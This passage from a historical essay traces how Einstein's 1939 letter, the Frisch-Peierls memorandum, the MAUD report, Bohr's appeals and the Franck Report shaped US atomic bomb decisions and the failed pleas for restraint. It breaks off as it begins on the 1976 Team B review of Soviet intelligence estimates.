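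| Speed up experiments with private money and industrial help | $6,000 in February 1940, then a $40,000 contract for Columbia in November |

Measured against what Einstein had asked for, this was a fairly good result. Roosevelt made the contact more official than Einstein had proposed, and the government paid for experiments that Einstein had expected donors to fund. The letter led directly to government action, as Roosevelt acknowledged in his reply. But the sums were tiny. By November 1940 the physicists had spent about $3,200 of the $6,000 on graphite and cadmium.

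### Why the work stalled

Some of the physicists blamed Briggs, but many leading scientists also doubted that a bomb was possible, at least in time for the war. An official who asked the experts whether to spend millions would not have heard a clear yes. Teller had calculated that it might take 30 tons of uranium to sustain an explosive chain reaction, far too much for an aircraft to carry. Gosling quotes Fermi's view in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb".

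The experiments also seemed more likely to lead to power than to weapons. Fermi and Szilard wanted to stack uranium and graphite in a large pile. The graphite would slow the neutrons, making them better at splitting the rare kind of uranium that fissions easily. Such a pile might drive a ship, but it would be too big for a bomb. A reaction that depended on slow neutrons would also probably blow the uranium apart before much of it had split.

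At its April 1940 meeting, the committee heard that a large part of a research institute in Berlin was now working on uranium, and those present generally felt that the Americans should work on it more intensively. The committee still made no definite recommendation, because measurements at Columbia would soon show how many neutrons graphite absorbs. In June a group of physicists proposed spending about $140,000 on further measurements and a mid-sized pile experiment. The $40,000 contract came five months later.

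Meanwhile Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, wanted a national body to direct science for the war. He met Roosevelt in June 1940, as France was falling, and got approval for the National Defense Research Committee in less than ten minutes. The Uranium Committee became one of its subcommittees, still under Briggs. This made it easier for the physicists to get money, but they now had to compete with radar and anti-submarine work, which could help soldiers much sooner. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects for a total of about $300,000, while a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million.

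Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, lobbied Bush in early 1941 to speed up the uranium research. Colleagues of his had just identified plutonium, a new element that also fissions and that a uranium pile might produce in quantity. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. The physicist Arthur Compton and his reviewers reported in May that a bomb was possible eventually, but certainly not before 1945, and they discussed it only in terms of slow neutrons. A follow-up report in July offered no prospect of immediate applications. Neither report gave Bush the reason he needed to move money from radar to uranium.

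### How Frisch and Peierls found a smaller bomb

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham, had already seen a way around the problem. In March 1940 they wrote a memorandum in two parts, one in plain language and one technical. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, asked how much uranium a bomb would need if somebody first removed nearly all of the common kind. Their reasoning went like this:

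1. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. In a block of ordinary uranium, collisions slow too many neutrons to energies at which uranium-238 swallows them, and the chain reaction dies out.
2. Mixing in water slows the neutrons further and makes them more effective. But each round of fission then takes about a ten-thousandth of a second, by which time the heat has burst the bomb. The explosion would be roughly as strong as one from ordinary explosives.
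3. In nearly pure uranium-235, almost every collision should cause fission, whatever the neutron's speed, so there is no need to slow anything down. Frisch and Peierls inferred this from theory. Nobody had a sample on which to test it.
4. They assumed that each nucleus presents a target (a "cross-section") of 10⁻²³ square centimetres to a passing neutron, and that the metal has a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre. A neutron would then travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting a nucleus.
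5. Neutrons that reach the surface escape. A larger sphere has less surface for its volume and so loses a smaller share of them. At 2.3 new neutrons per fission, gains and losses balance when the radius is 0.8 times the average distance travelled, or 2.1 centimetres. This is the critical size.
6. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 39 cubic centimetres, which at 15 grams each comes to roughly 600 grams.
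7. Fast neutrons cross 2.6 centimetres in a few billionths of a second, so a slightly larger sphere would release a great deal of energy before it flew apart. They estimated that 5 kilograms would match several thousand tons of dynamite.

A sphere with a radius of 2.1 centimetres is about the size of a golf ball. Einstein had described a bomb that might have to be carried by ship, and Teller's estimate of 30 tons was some 50,000 times the new figure of about 600 grams. The new figure was smaller because Frisch and Peierls had considered a different material, pure uranium-235, not because the physics of fission had changed in the seven months since the letter.

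The 600-gram estimate was "far too low" but the analysis was "fundamentally sound", according to *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024). The result is very sensitive to step 4. If the nuclei are half as easy to hit, the neutrons travel twice as far, the critical radius doubles, and the mass goes up eightfold. Frisch and Peierls said that the critical size was their one real uncertainty, that it rested on unconfirmed theory, and that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle it. As it turned out, a bomber could carry the weapon even if their estimate was too low by a factor of ten or more.

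Their memorandum was a much more specific warning than Einstein's letter. They gave a size, an explosive yield, a separation method and a rough count of the equipment (about 100,000 tubes to produce 100 grams a day). They told the government to start production as soon as possible, because no shelter would work and the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of another. They also asked for secrecy and for teams to detect radiation, and named a professor in Munich whose whereabouts British intelligence might check. They doubted that Britain should ever use the weapon, because it would probably kill large numbers of civilians.

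### The MAUD report

Neither man was nearly as famous as Einstein. Mark Oliphant, a senior physicist at Birmingham, took up their case, and his advocacy led to a government committee code-named MAUD, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The committee spent the next fifteen months testing the idea.

The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote in its July report that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief", but now thought that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would be equivalent to 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant producing three bombs a month would cost about £5 million (some $20 million at the time). After consulting Imperial Chemical Industries about the schedule, the committee thought Britain could have enough uranium-235 for one bomb by the end of 1943. It admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, but thought any error in the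 critical size was unlikely to change its conclusions. It recommended giving the project the highest priority and collaborating more closely with the Americans, who it understood were working mostly on nuclear power.

The MAUD report gave a cost, a date and a next step, so an official in London or Washington could act on it. An industrial company had helped work out the schedule, and the scientists who wrote the report had started out doubtful.

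The British sent the committee's findings to Briggs, who locked them away, so American physicists working on uranium did not see them. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum had also gone to Washington without reaching those physicists. In August 1941 a frustrated Oliphant visited Berkeley to talk to Lawrence. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, describes Oliphant as an emissary whom the British sent to make sure the Americans had understood.

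This story somewhat overstates the roles of Briggs and Oliphant. Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, had received a draft of the report in July through their own liaison office in London. Bush, the man who mattered most, therefore already had the news while Briggs kept the report in his safe, and Oliphant more likely corroborated it. Lawrence, Compton and Conant discussed it in Chicago in September, and Smyth says that "a number of persons" then told Bush to push the work. He mentions Oliphant's talks only as one example of many informal discussions.

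### Bush's meeting with Roosevelt

Conant received the official report on 3 October 1941. Six days later Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace, without waiting for a third Academy review he had ordered partly to check the British figures. He summarised the British findings, discussed what a bomb might cost and how long it might take, and stressed how uncertain all of it was.

Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible, but not to begin production without further permission. They agreed that the money would come from a special source, that the two countries would exchange information fully, and that only a handful of people would discuss policy. In *Bush’s Letter to Roosevelt*, Bush (1942) dated his instructions to expedite the work to this meeting.

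Bush was in a far stronger position than Sachs had been. Since June he had headed the new Office of Scientific Research and Development, which reported directly to the president. He could deliver the warning and then run the resulting programme, whereas Sachs had to hand the matter over to Briggs.

The third review arrived on 6 November. Compton's group now thought that 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a powerful bomb, and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million. Even the lower figure for the uranium was more than three times the Frisch–Peierls estimate. Smyth says that Compton's group had not seen the British review. If so, the two assessments were independent, but some later accounts say the group had copies. Bush sent the findings to Roosevelt on 27 November, and announced the reorganisation just before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December. On 18 December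 Conant told the uranium section that the policy was now an "all-out effort", in Smyth's words. Roosevelt returned the report in January 1942 with a note that began "OK". By that summer the plan was for the Army to take over most of the work and receive about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget.

### Did the letter start the Manhattan Project?

Popular histories usually say that the letter led to the bomb programme. The National Archives' *Found in the Archives* says, "The action FDR required would evolve into the Manhattan Project." Stoff argues that the letter persuaded Roosevelt to begin the steps that led to the bomb, and calls it a master plan for the project. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History mentions the MAUD report but has "no doubt" that the letter was vital.

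There is some support for the view that the letter led to the bomb programme. It produced the first government committee on uranium, and the same body, renamed and enlarged, was still in charge in 1941. The committee's first money helped pay for graphite, and encouraging measurements on graphite at Columbia strengthened Sachs's case for more support in May 1940. Once Lawrence's colleagues had identified plutonium, the pile that Fermi and Szilard were working towards became a possible route to a bomb. Gosling's description of Roosevelt's approval in October 1939 as "merely the first decision among many" seems to fit this view fairly well.

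"Master plan" is much too strong, though. Einstein proposed an unofficial go-between and a collection among private donors.

Wellerstein argues that the bomb might well have arrived at about the same time without the letter. Other people had already told Roosevelt about fission, so something like the Uranium Committee might have appeared anyway. It also isn't clear that the committee was needed, because by early 1941 it had failed to convince the scientists who ran war research that a bomb was worth attempting. The push came from Britain, and Wellerstein doubts that the United States would have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without it.

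The British case is the best evidence for Wellerstein's argument, because it shows what a similar government did without a letter from Einstein. Britain had less money and was under attack, but by July 1941 it had a costed plan for a bomb. Bush's research organisation didn't depend on the letter either. He created it to mobilise science in general, and he would have had the power to take up the MAUD report even without a uranium committee.

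The letter may even have delayed the bomb. It led Roosevelt to give the subject to Briggs, who later locked up the better warning. Without a uranium committee already in place, Roosevelt might have seen sooner that he needed one. This is speculation, and the graphite work is evidence against it. However, private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940, so the physicists at Columbia would probably have carried on without the government's $6,000, though more slowly.

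The letter clearly led to the Uranium Committee and probably brought some of the pile research forward by months. The evidence that it caused the Manhattan Project is weak. The Energy Department's own pages give conflicting accounts, and OSTI's *Vannevar Bush* says that Roosevelt's note of January 1942 set the project in motion.

The government helped spread the stronger claim that the letter led to the bomb. Smyth's official account gave the letter half a sentence, in which Sachs goes to see Roosevelt "supported by a letter from Einstein". But Wellerstein found that many of the early copies the government distributed had the letter enclosed. Einstein was a well-known pacifist, so his apparent support for the bomb made it harder to object to. This symbolic uptake came six years after the letter was written, and it has given later advocates, including those who now want a "Manhattan Project"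 for AI, a simpler precedent than the record supports.

### The German bomb that did not exist

Fear of Germany drove the whole sequence, including Szilard's trip to Long Island and Roosevelt's decision to act. In 1941 the MAUD Committee still noted that Germany had taken great trouble to obtain heavy water, which is useful for slowing neutrons.

Germany had a fission programme, but Gosling concludes that it was "little nearer" to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Allies did not find this out until a scientific intelligence mission in 1944. German scientists failed to get close to a bomb mainly because their government never settled on a coherent strategy. The American project did nothing to stop them, so this was not a case of the preparedness paradox.

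The warning that officials heeded was right about the physics but wrong about Germany, and the mistaken part did much to persuade them. I would not call the mistake unreasonable by the standards of 1939, since fission had been discovered in Berlin, Germany had able physicists, and it had stopped exporting uranium ore. But an export ban is weak evidence of a weapons programme, and the fear was hard to disprove. Frisch and Peierls pointed out that a separation plant need not be large enough to attract attention, so finding no sign of one would not be reassuring. They were also more candid than most about what they did not know, and thought it "quite possible" that no German had yet had their idea.

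The same thing happened with the schedule. The MAUD Committee expected material for a bomb to be ready by the end of 1943. Compton's group, in the report that disappointed Bush, had said a bomb would not be ready before 1945, and the first test took place in July 1945. Perhaps the British would have been right if work had started earlier. Still, Bush and Roosevelt acted on the MAUD report, whose date was less accurate, and they probably would not have diverted scarce engineers in 1941 to a weapon they did not expect for four years.

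Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would not succeed, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". He was conceding that his advice had depended on the German threat, not on the physics.

### Security and the letter's authors

The government acted on Einstein's letter but did not trust him with secret work. In July 1940, nine months after Roosevelt thanked him, Army intelligence refused to clear him. The museum attributes the refusal to his pacifism, but the FBI gave a broader reason. It would not recommend employing him on secret matters "in view of his radical background", as quoted in The History Reader's *Albert Einstein and the Atomic Bomb*. In late 1941 Bush considered asking Einstein to help with a method of separating uranium but decided against it, partly because of Einstein's politics and partly because he thought Einstein's approach too abstract for a practical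 problem. JF Ptak Science Books (2015) notes that Einstein did no war work until May 1943, when the Navy hired him part-time.

The officials objected to Einstein's politics, which were well known before 1939, and there is no sign that the letter counted against him, so none of this was backlash in the sense used here. Roosevelt took Einstein's warning seriously while the Army and the FBI considered Einstein himself a risk.

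The government treated Szilard more harshly and less consistently. When Bush took over the Uranium Committee in June 1940, he barred foreign-born scientists from membership for security reasons, which excluded the people who had prompted its creation. Army intelligence was investigating Szilard and Fermi that summer. But the committee still needed these scientists, so its members went on consulting Wigner and Teller, and by the summer of 1941 Szilard sat on two of its subcommittees.

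General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942, wanted Szilard off the project. That October he drafted a letter to the Attorney General describing Szilard as an "enemy alien" and proposing to intern him for the rest of the war. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, only a hasty telegram from Compton stopped him from sending it. In June 1943 security officials recommended ending the surveillance of Szilard, but Groves ordered them to continue it "despite the barrenness of the results". Szilard spent the last months of the war trying to prevent the bomb's use on Japan.

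## Why the Franck Report and other pleas for restraint failed

Another scientist on the project, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, had urged restraint before Szilard. In 1944 he took a proposal for international control of the bomb to Roosevelt and to Winston Churchill, the British prime minister. They rejected it and ordered enquiries into him. The Chicago scientists who wrote the Franck Report in June 1945 never reached anyone so senior. Government advisers considered their main request more carefully, but also rejected it.

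### Bohr's case for telling the Soviet Union

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and learned about the bomb project when he reached England. He set out his argument in memoranda of July 1944 and March 1945. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes long extracts from both.

Bohr thought the American and British lead could not last, because physicists everywhere knew the principles and the materials were becoming easier to produce. To prevent an arms race, governments would have to open their factories and military preparations to one another, and none would do that without a guarantee of its security. He also expected the allies to fall out over economic and social questions after the war. He therefore wanted Washington and London to approach Moscow while they were still fighting Germany together and nobody yet had a bomb. If they waited until they had the bomb,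 the approach might look like coercion.

The first step Bohr proposed only required governments to ask each other what they would do if physics made such weapons possible, without explaining how to build one. He thought this was also the only way to find out whether the other governments were sincere. He did not ask Roosevelt to give up using the bomb, and wrote that the approach need not interfere with the project's military purpose.

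### The meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr owed his access to officials who shared his worries. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) uses British archives to show how closely they managed him. The most important of these officials was Sir John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who ran the British side of the project. In March 1944 Anderson wrote to Churchill that the long-run choice was between international control and an arms race. He wanted to brief the War Cabinet, start a study of international control and perhaps invite the Russians to help design it. Churchill refused, writing "What can they do about it?" beside the request to inform more people. After Churchill refused again in April, Anderson tried sending Bohr, a famous physicist, to see him.

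Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, warned Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, about Bohr's vagueness and "inarticulate whisper", and proposed sending a short summary before the meeting. Bohr and Cherwell saw Churchill on 16 May. Churchill kept interrupting to talk to Cherwell about other things, and after half an hour he told Bohr he would be honoured to receive a letter, but not about politics.

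Bohr followed this instruction too closely. *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944) describes the great factories in America and compares the physicists with alchemists. It mentions competition and control only in general terms, and does not name the Soviet Union or ask for talks with it.

Roosevelt seemed more sympathetic. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who knew both Bohr and Roosevelt, arranged a meeting for 26 August. Bohr came away encouraged and wrote to thank the president on 7 September. In the letter, reprinted in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), he suggested that scientists who had known each other before the war might help to convey what was at stake. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, later thought this letter might have done harm. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had invited Bohr to Russia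 that spring, so a proposal for contacts between physicists could easily have alarmed anyone worried about security.

### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Less than two weeks later, Churchill visited Roosevelt at his home in Hyde Park, New York, where they initialled a short note of their agreement. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they rejected a suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the project with a view to an international agreement. The bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration," be used against Japan. British and American cooperation would continue after the war. They also wanted enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

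Bohr wanted somebody with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin, and a public announcement only if the governments reached an understanding. In The New York Review of Books, Oppenheimer blamed a "total misunderstanding" of what Bohr was after. This was distortion, since the leaders turned down a request to inform the world, which Bohr had not made. Even more strangely, *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), written three days after the refusal, shows that Bush believed Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace that Britain and America would maintain by controlling the bomb themselves.

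It's hard to tell where these errors began, because Roosevelt kept no minutes at Hyde Park, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Bohr may have caused some of them. In a 1964 talk, which Meade (2023) edited as *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Oppenheimer recalled General Groves arriving at Los Alamos stiff and limping after a train journey with Bohr. "I have been listening to Bohr," Groves explained. But confusion can't fully account for the refusal, because Churchill had also rejected Anderson's memorandum in March, which was clear.

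Many historians believe that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Hymans argues that he mainly wanted a permanent partnership with the United States, and did not understand how much the bomb would change until he read the full report of the first test on 22 July 1945. Churchill then dropped his objection to telling the Russians about the bomb, nearly three weeks after Britain had formally consented to its use against Japan. If Hymans is right, Bohr's argument could hardly have worked in 1944, because Churchill did not yet accept its premise.

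The order to investigate Bohr was backlash, though it was brief. Cherwell and Bush both vouched for him, and Bush reported in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and Groves saw little danger of indiscretion. The suspicion still ended Bohr's contact with Roosevelt, and he never managed to see Stimson. The officials who had promoted him then obstructed him. When he wanted to return to America in July 1945, Anderson resolved to keep him in London until after the bomb was dropped.

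Roosevelt was less certain about using the bomb than the note implies. On 22 September he asked Bush whether to drop it on the Japanese or only test it at home and threaten them. Bush replied that the question could wait, and Roosevelt agreed. This was perhaps the best chance to argue for restraint during the war, but nobody at the meeting had a proposal ready.

### What the Interim Committee had already decided

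After Roosevelt's death in April 1945, Bush passed Bohr's memoranda to Stimson. In May Stimson began chairing the Interim Committee, which was to advise on using the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. Its members included Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, who soon became Secretary of State. A Scientific Panel of Compton, Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer advised it.

The committee considered a demonstration before the Chicago scientists wrote about one. According to Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report*, Lawrence suggested it on 31 May, and the group discussed and rejected it over lunch. They objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would use up the shock of a new weapon. The group preferred to bomb a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, without warning, and Stimson told President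 Truman so on 6 June.

He also told Truman that most members favoured international agreements, with public research and a system of inspection. So the committee and the Chicago scientists both wanted some kind of international control. They disagreed mainly about whether to seek it before or after bombing Japan.

### The argument of the Franck Report

Compton briefed the Chicago laboratory on 2 June, and seven scientists there finished their report nine days later. James Franck, a refugee from Germany and a Nobel laureate, chaired the group, which included Szilard. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the text. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, reasoned as follows:

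1. Secrecy will protect the United States for only a few years. British scientists know the basic facts, French ones can soon catch up, and Russian ones understood the essentials in 1940. Nor can anyone corner the supply of uranium, since a country as large as the Soviet Union probably has some. Other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten.
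2. Having more bombs than an enemy will not prevent a surprise attack, and may tempt a weaker enemy to strike first. American industry and population are crowded into a few cities. Ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy 500 square miles or more.
3. That leaves two forms of protection: an international agreement with real inspection, or moving people and factories out of the big cities.
4. Every major power has reason to fear nuclear war, so only a lack of trust stands in the way of an agreement.
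5. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust. Other countries would not believe that a nation which had secretly built and suddenly used such a weapon sincerely wanted to abolish it.
6. The United States should therefore show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It could still use the bomb on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.
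7. If an agreement is out of reach, early use is an even worse idea, because it starts the arms race at once. It would be better to keep quiet for the five or six years needed to build a substantial stockpile, while other countries rely on guesswork.

Point 7 was meant to show officials who did not trust Stalin that they too had a reason to hold back, "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". But it makes the advice harder to follow, because the hopeful case calls for showing the bomb and the pessimistic case calls for hiding it. It also fits badly with point 2, which gives little value to the larger stockpile that delay would allow. And the Soviet Union had spies inside the project, so it did not have to guess.

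The report offered little to an official trying to end the war. Franck and his colleagues doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's resistance, since ordinary bombing had already burned much of its largest cities. They thought the loss of trust might outweigh the American lives a sudden attack would save, but they did not estimate that number.

The Franck Report offered only preliminary suggestions for international control. International agents could ration uranium ore at the mines, which would rule out large-scale nuclear power as well as bombs. Alternatively, countries could produce as much as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound of uranium.

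### From Chicago to Potsdam

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says that one of Stimson's aides untruthfully told him the secretary was out of town, so Franck left the report with an assistant. Compton added a covering note objecting that the group had not mentioned either the "probable net saving of many lives" or the argument that the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like unless the bomb was used in this one. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report.

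Compton had prompted the report by briefing the laboratory, sent it on with a rebuttal, and sat on the panel that considered it. On 16 June Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because military use might weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others thought that using the bomb would save American lives and also improve international prospects. The panel leaned towards the second group. It could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Its four members also said they had no special competence in political or military problems.

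This fairly summarized the hopeful half of the Franck Report but left out its argument for delay. The panel also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it and inviting their suggestions for cooperation, which brought it closer to Bohr's position than the Chicago group had come.

The Interim Committee agreed on 21 June that the bomb should fall as soon as possible and without warning. As Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes it, the committee kept only part of the advice about allies. In July Truman met Stalin at Potsdam, outside Berlin, and told him casually about a powerful new weapon. By Truman's account, Stalin wished him luck with it. The request had shrunk at each stage:

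| Who | What to tell the Soviet Union |
|---|---|
| Bohr, 1944 | Open private talks on shared control before the bomb exists |
| Scientific Panel, 16 June 1945 | Atomic weapons may soon be ready, and suggestions for cooperation are welcome |
| Interim Committee, 21 June 1945 | The United States is preparing to use a new kind of weapon on Japan |
| Truman at Potsdam, July 1945 | The United States has a powerful new weapon |

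### The Szilard petition

Szilard had already given Byrnes a memorandum, according to the introduction to Szilard's later article *To Stalin*. After the Franck Report failed, he and 69 others in Chicago signed a petition to Truman on 17 July, the day after the first atomic test. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History counts another 67 signatures at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee.

*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), addressed to Truman, argued that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified until the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. If Japan still refused, the petition allowed that the United States might "in certain circumstances" have to use the bomb, but only after seriously considering its moral responsibilities.

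Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August, but its main condition was roughly met anyway. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept them. The declaration threatened destruction without mentioning an atomic bomb, and its terms may have been less detailed than the petition's signatories wanted. A historian who had only the petition and the declaration could easily credit Szilard with influence he did not have.

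### Why the requests failed

Gatekeeping explains only part of the failure. An aide lied to Franck and the petition never reached Truman, but several people with similar requests did get through. Bohr spoke to both Roosevelt and Churchill, and Anderson wrote to Churchill repeatedly. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, raised the possibility of giving Japan 48 hours' warning with Stimson on his own initiative. Hymans reports that Churchill urged Truman on 18 July to lighten the surrender terms. None of these appeals changed the plan to bomb without a specific warning.

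The Chicago group finished the Franck Report five days after Stimson had briefed Truman, and the lateness certainly hurt its chances. The group could hardly have been quicker, because it learned of the committee's conclusions only on 2 June. However, Bohr had made his case more than a year earlier and had been no more successful.

The Franck group had no good answer to the panel's reply, because nobody could promise that an explosion on an empty island would make Japan surrender. The lunchtime objections about prisoners and anti-aircraft fire were weaker, since they applied to an announced demonstration over Japan but not to one in a desert in front of foreign observers. Stimson's advisers also applied an uneven standard when they rejected a demonstration because it seemed unlikely to end the war, but approved direct use without being sure that it would.

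The requests probably failed mainly because they ran against a policy that officials already took for granted. They had built the bomb to use in the war, and anyone proposing otherwise had to show that the alternative would work. The Hyde Park note alone can't have created this widespread assumption. It mentioned only possible use, and according to an official footnote to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, American officials lacked an authenticated copy after Roosevelt's death.

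Even if Franck had reached Stimson, Hiroshima probably would still have been bombed. Stimson's committee had already considered a demonstration, and the panel presented the case for one again on 16 June. Michael Krepon writes in *The Franck Report* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) that Stimson and his advisers found the recommendations unpersuasive. That seems right about the substance of the recommendations, whether or not Stimson read the text.

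A meeting between Franck and Stimson might have made more difference to what Truman told Stalin. Stimson was receptive to this part of the scientists' case. On 3 July he advised Truman to tell Stalin about the bomb and say that it could become a force for peace. By his own account he lost his nerve at Potsdam when he saw what the Red Army was like, but in September, on his last day in Washington, he argued in cabinet for an open approach to Russia. Franck would have needed to press a point that his report barely made, since it did not ask for private talks with Moscow before a demonstration.

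### The higher bar for restraint

Requests for restraint seem harder to get approved than requests to build something, partly because more people have to agree to them. In 1941 Bush needed only Roosevelt's approval to expand the uranium work. In 1944 Anderson, Cherwell, Halifax and Dale all wanted Britain to take international control seriously, but Churchill's refusal was enough to stop them.

An official who holds back also gives up something visible now, such as an earlier end to a war, to avoid a later harm that may never come. If restraint works, the official may get no credit because of the preparedness paradox. Money already spent adds to the pressure to act. Franck and his colleagues expected officials to say that Congress and the public would demand a return on the project. They replied that the country had large stocks of poison gas, yet most Americans opposed using it even to shorten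 the war.

The Franck Report also had to prove more than Einstein's 1939 letter, which only had to make a bomb seem possible enough to justify more research. The report had to show that forgoing a surprise attack was better than a plan already under way.

These cases are weak evidence for a general rule because they all come from one secret project during one war and involve many of the same people. Secrecy also prevented the scientists from seeking allies in Congress or the press, an option open to people who call for slowing AI development.

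### International control in 1946

After the war, international control became official policy. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under-secretary, and Acheson set up a panel under David Lilienthal that included Oppenheimer. Their plan of March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, gave an international agency control of dangerous activities and left the rest to national and private research. They saw little hope in an agency that merely policed countries bound by a promise to "outlaw" atomic weapons. Franck and his colleagues had also dismissed paper agreements, but they had relied on inspectors and rationing, so the official plan went further.

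The dates make it doubtful that the government was belatedly adopting the Franck Report's ideas. In January 1946, Rabinowitch asked the government to declassify the report, and a censored version appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 1 May, six weeks after the official plan. Any earlier influence must have come through people who had seen it in secret, such as Oppenheimer. Bush and Conant had written to Stimson about post-war control in September 1944, and the Interim Committee favoured inspections before the Franck group finished writing. Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, says that neither the committee nor its panel seriously considered the report's proposals on control. The report more likely helped to shape public debate. Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, calls it the seminal document on nuclear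 arms control after its publication.

Bohr is more likely to have influenced the plan, because Oppenheimer knew his ideas well. But Bohr thought it put too little weight on openness, and he complained that action was needed, as it had been in making the bomb.

The United States presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet government feared that it would preserve the American monopoly, and declined to endorse it that December. The Franck Report was broadly right about what came next. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and the arms race followed. It is unclear whether a demonstration would have prevented this. The Soviet reaction in 1946 fits Bohr's warning that a late approach would look like coercion, but it doesn't show that an early one would have succeeded. Oppenheimer admired Bohr's plan and regretted that nobody had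 tried it, but in the talk that Meade edited, he said that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope" that it would have worked.

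## Team B and the charge of distortion

By 1976, thirty years into the arms race that Franck and his colleagues had predicted, the US government had a standing system for estimating Soviet forces and no longer relied on physicists to come forward with warnings about nuclear dangers. Team B warned that year that the system was too complacent, and accused the official analysts of misreading the evidence. Critics have accused Team B of the same thing ever since.

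### The official estimates and their critics

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' joint judgement on a question, usually with a forecast. In the 1970s the CIA led the drafting of the estimates on Soviet nuclear forces and negotiated the text with the State Department and the military intelligence services, which could record dissents. The Director of Central Intelligence then issued the estimates. One annual series covered Soviet forces for intercontinental war, with forecasts about ten years ahead.

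Critics had good reason to distrust this series. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the forecasts with what the Soviet Union later built. In 1964 the agencies expected it to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Even the Air Force, which dissented, had guessed no higher than 900. The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and would not try to match the United States. Earlier, the agencies had overestimated the Soviet force, predicting in December 1957 that it would have up to 500 missiles by mid-1961, when it had four.

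The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, thought the estimates were still too mild. One of its members was Edward Teller, who had driven Szilard to Einstein's cottage in 1939. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board's chairman, George Anderson, proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Gerald Ford in August 1975. Outsiders would study the agencies' secret data and see whether it supported different conclusions. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already in preparation. After Teller and two colleagues examined it, the board found weaknesses and repeated its request in April 1976. George Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed.

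### How the organisers chose the panels

Of the three outside panels, one studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another air defences, and the third Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. Its members included Daniel Graham, a retired general, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, and Paul Wolfowitz, a young official. The team's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that the organisers deliberately picked people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates suggested.

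Able advocates can usually make a good case for a claim, so their success doesn't show that the claim is true. The panel also had only twelve weeks, and its members conceded that haste hurt the result.

### The argument about Soviet objectives

Team B reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Most American knowledge of Soviet forces comes from satellites and listening devices, which reveal what weapons exist but say little about what they are for.
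2. Nobody can interpret the weapons without some view of their purpose. Analysts who avoid the question end up assuming that Soviet leaders think like Americans. Team B called this "mirror-imaging".
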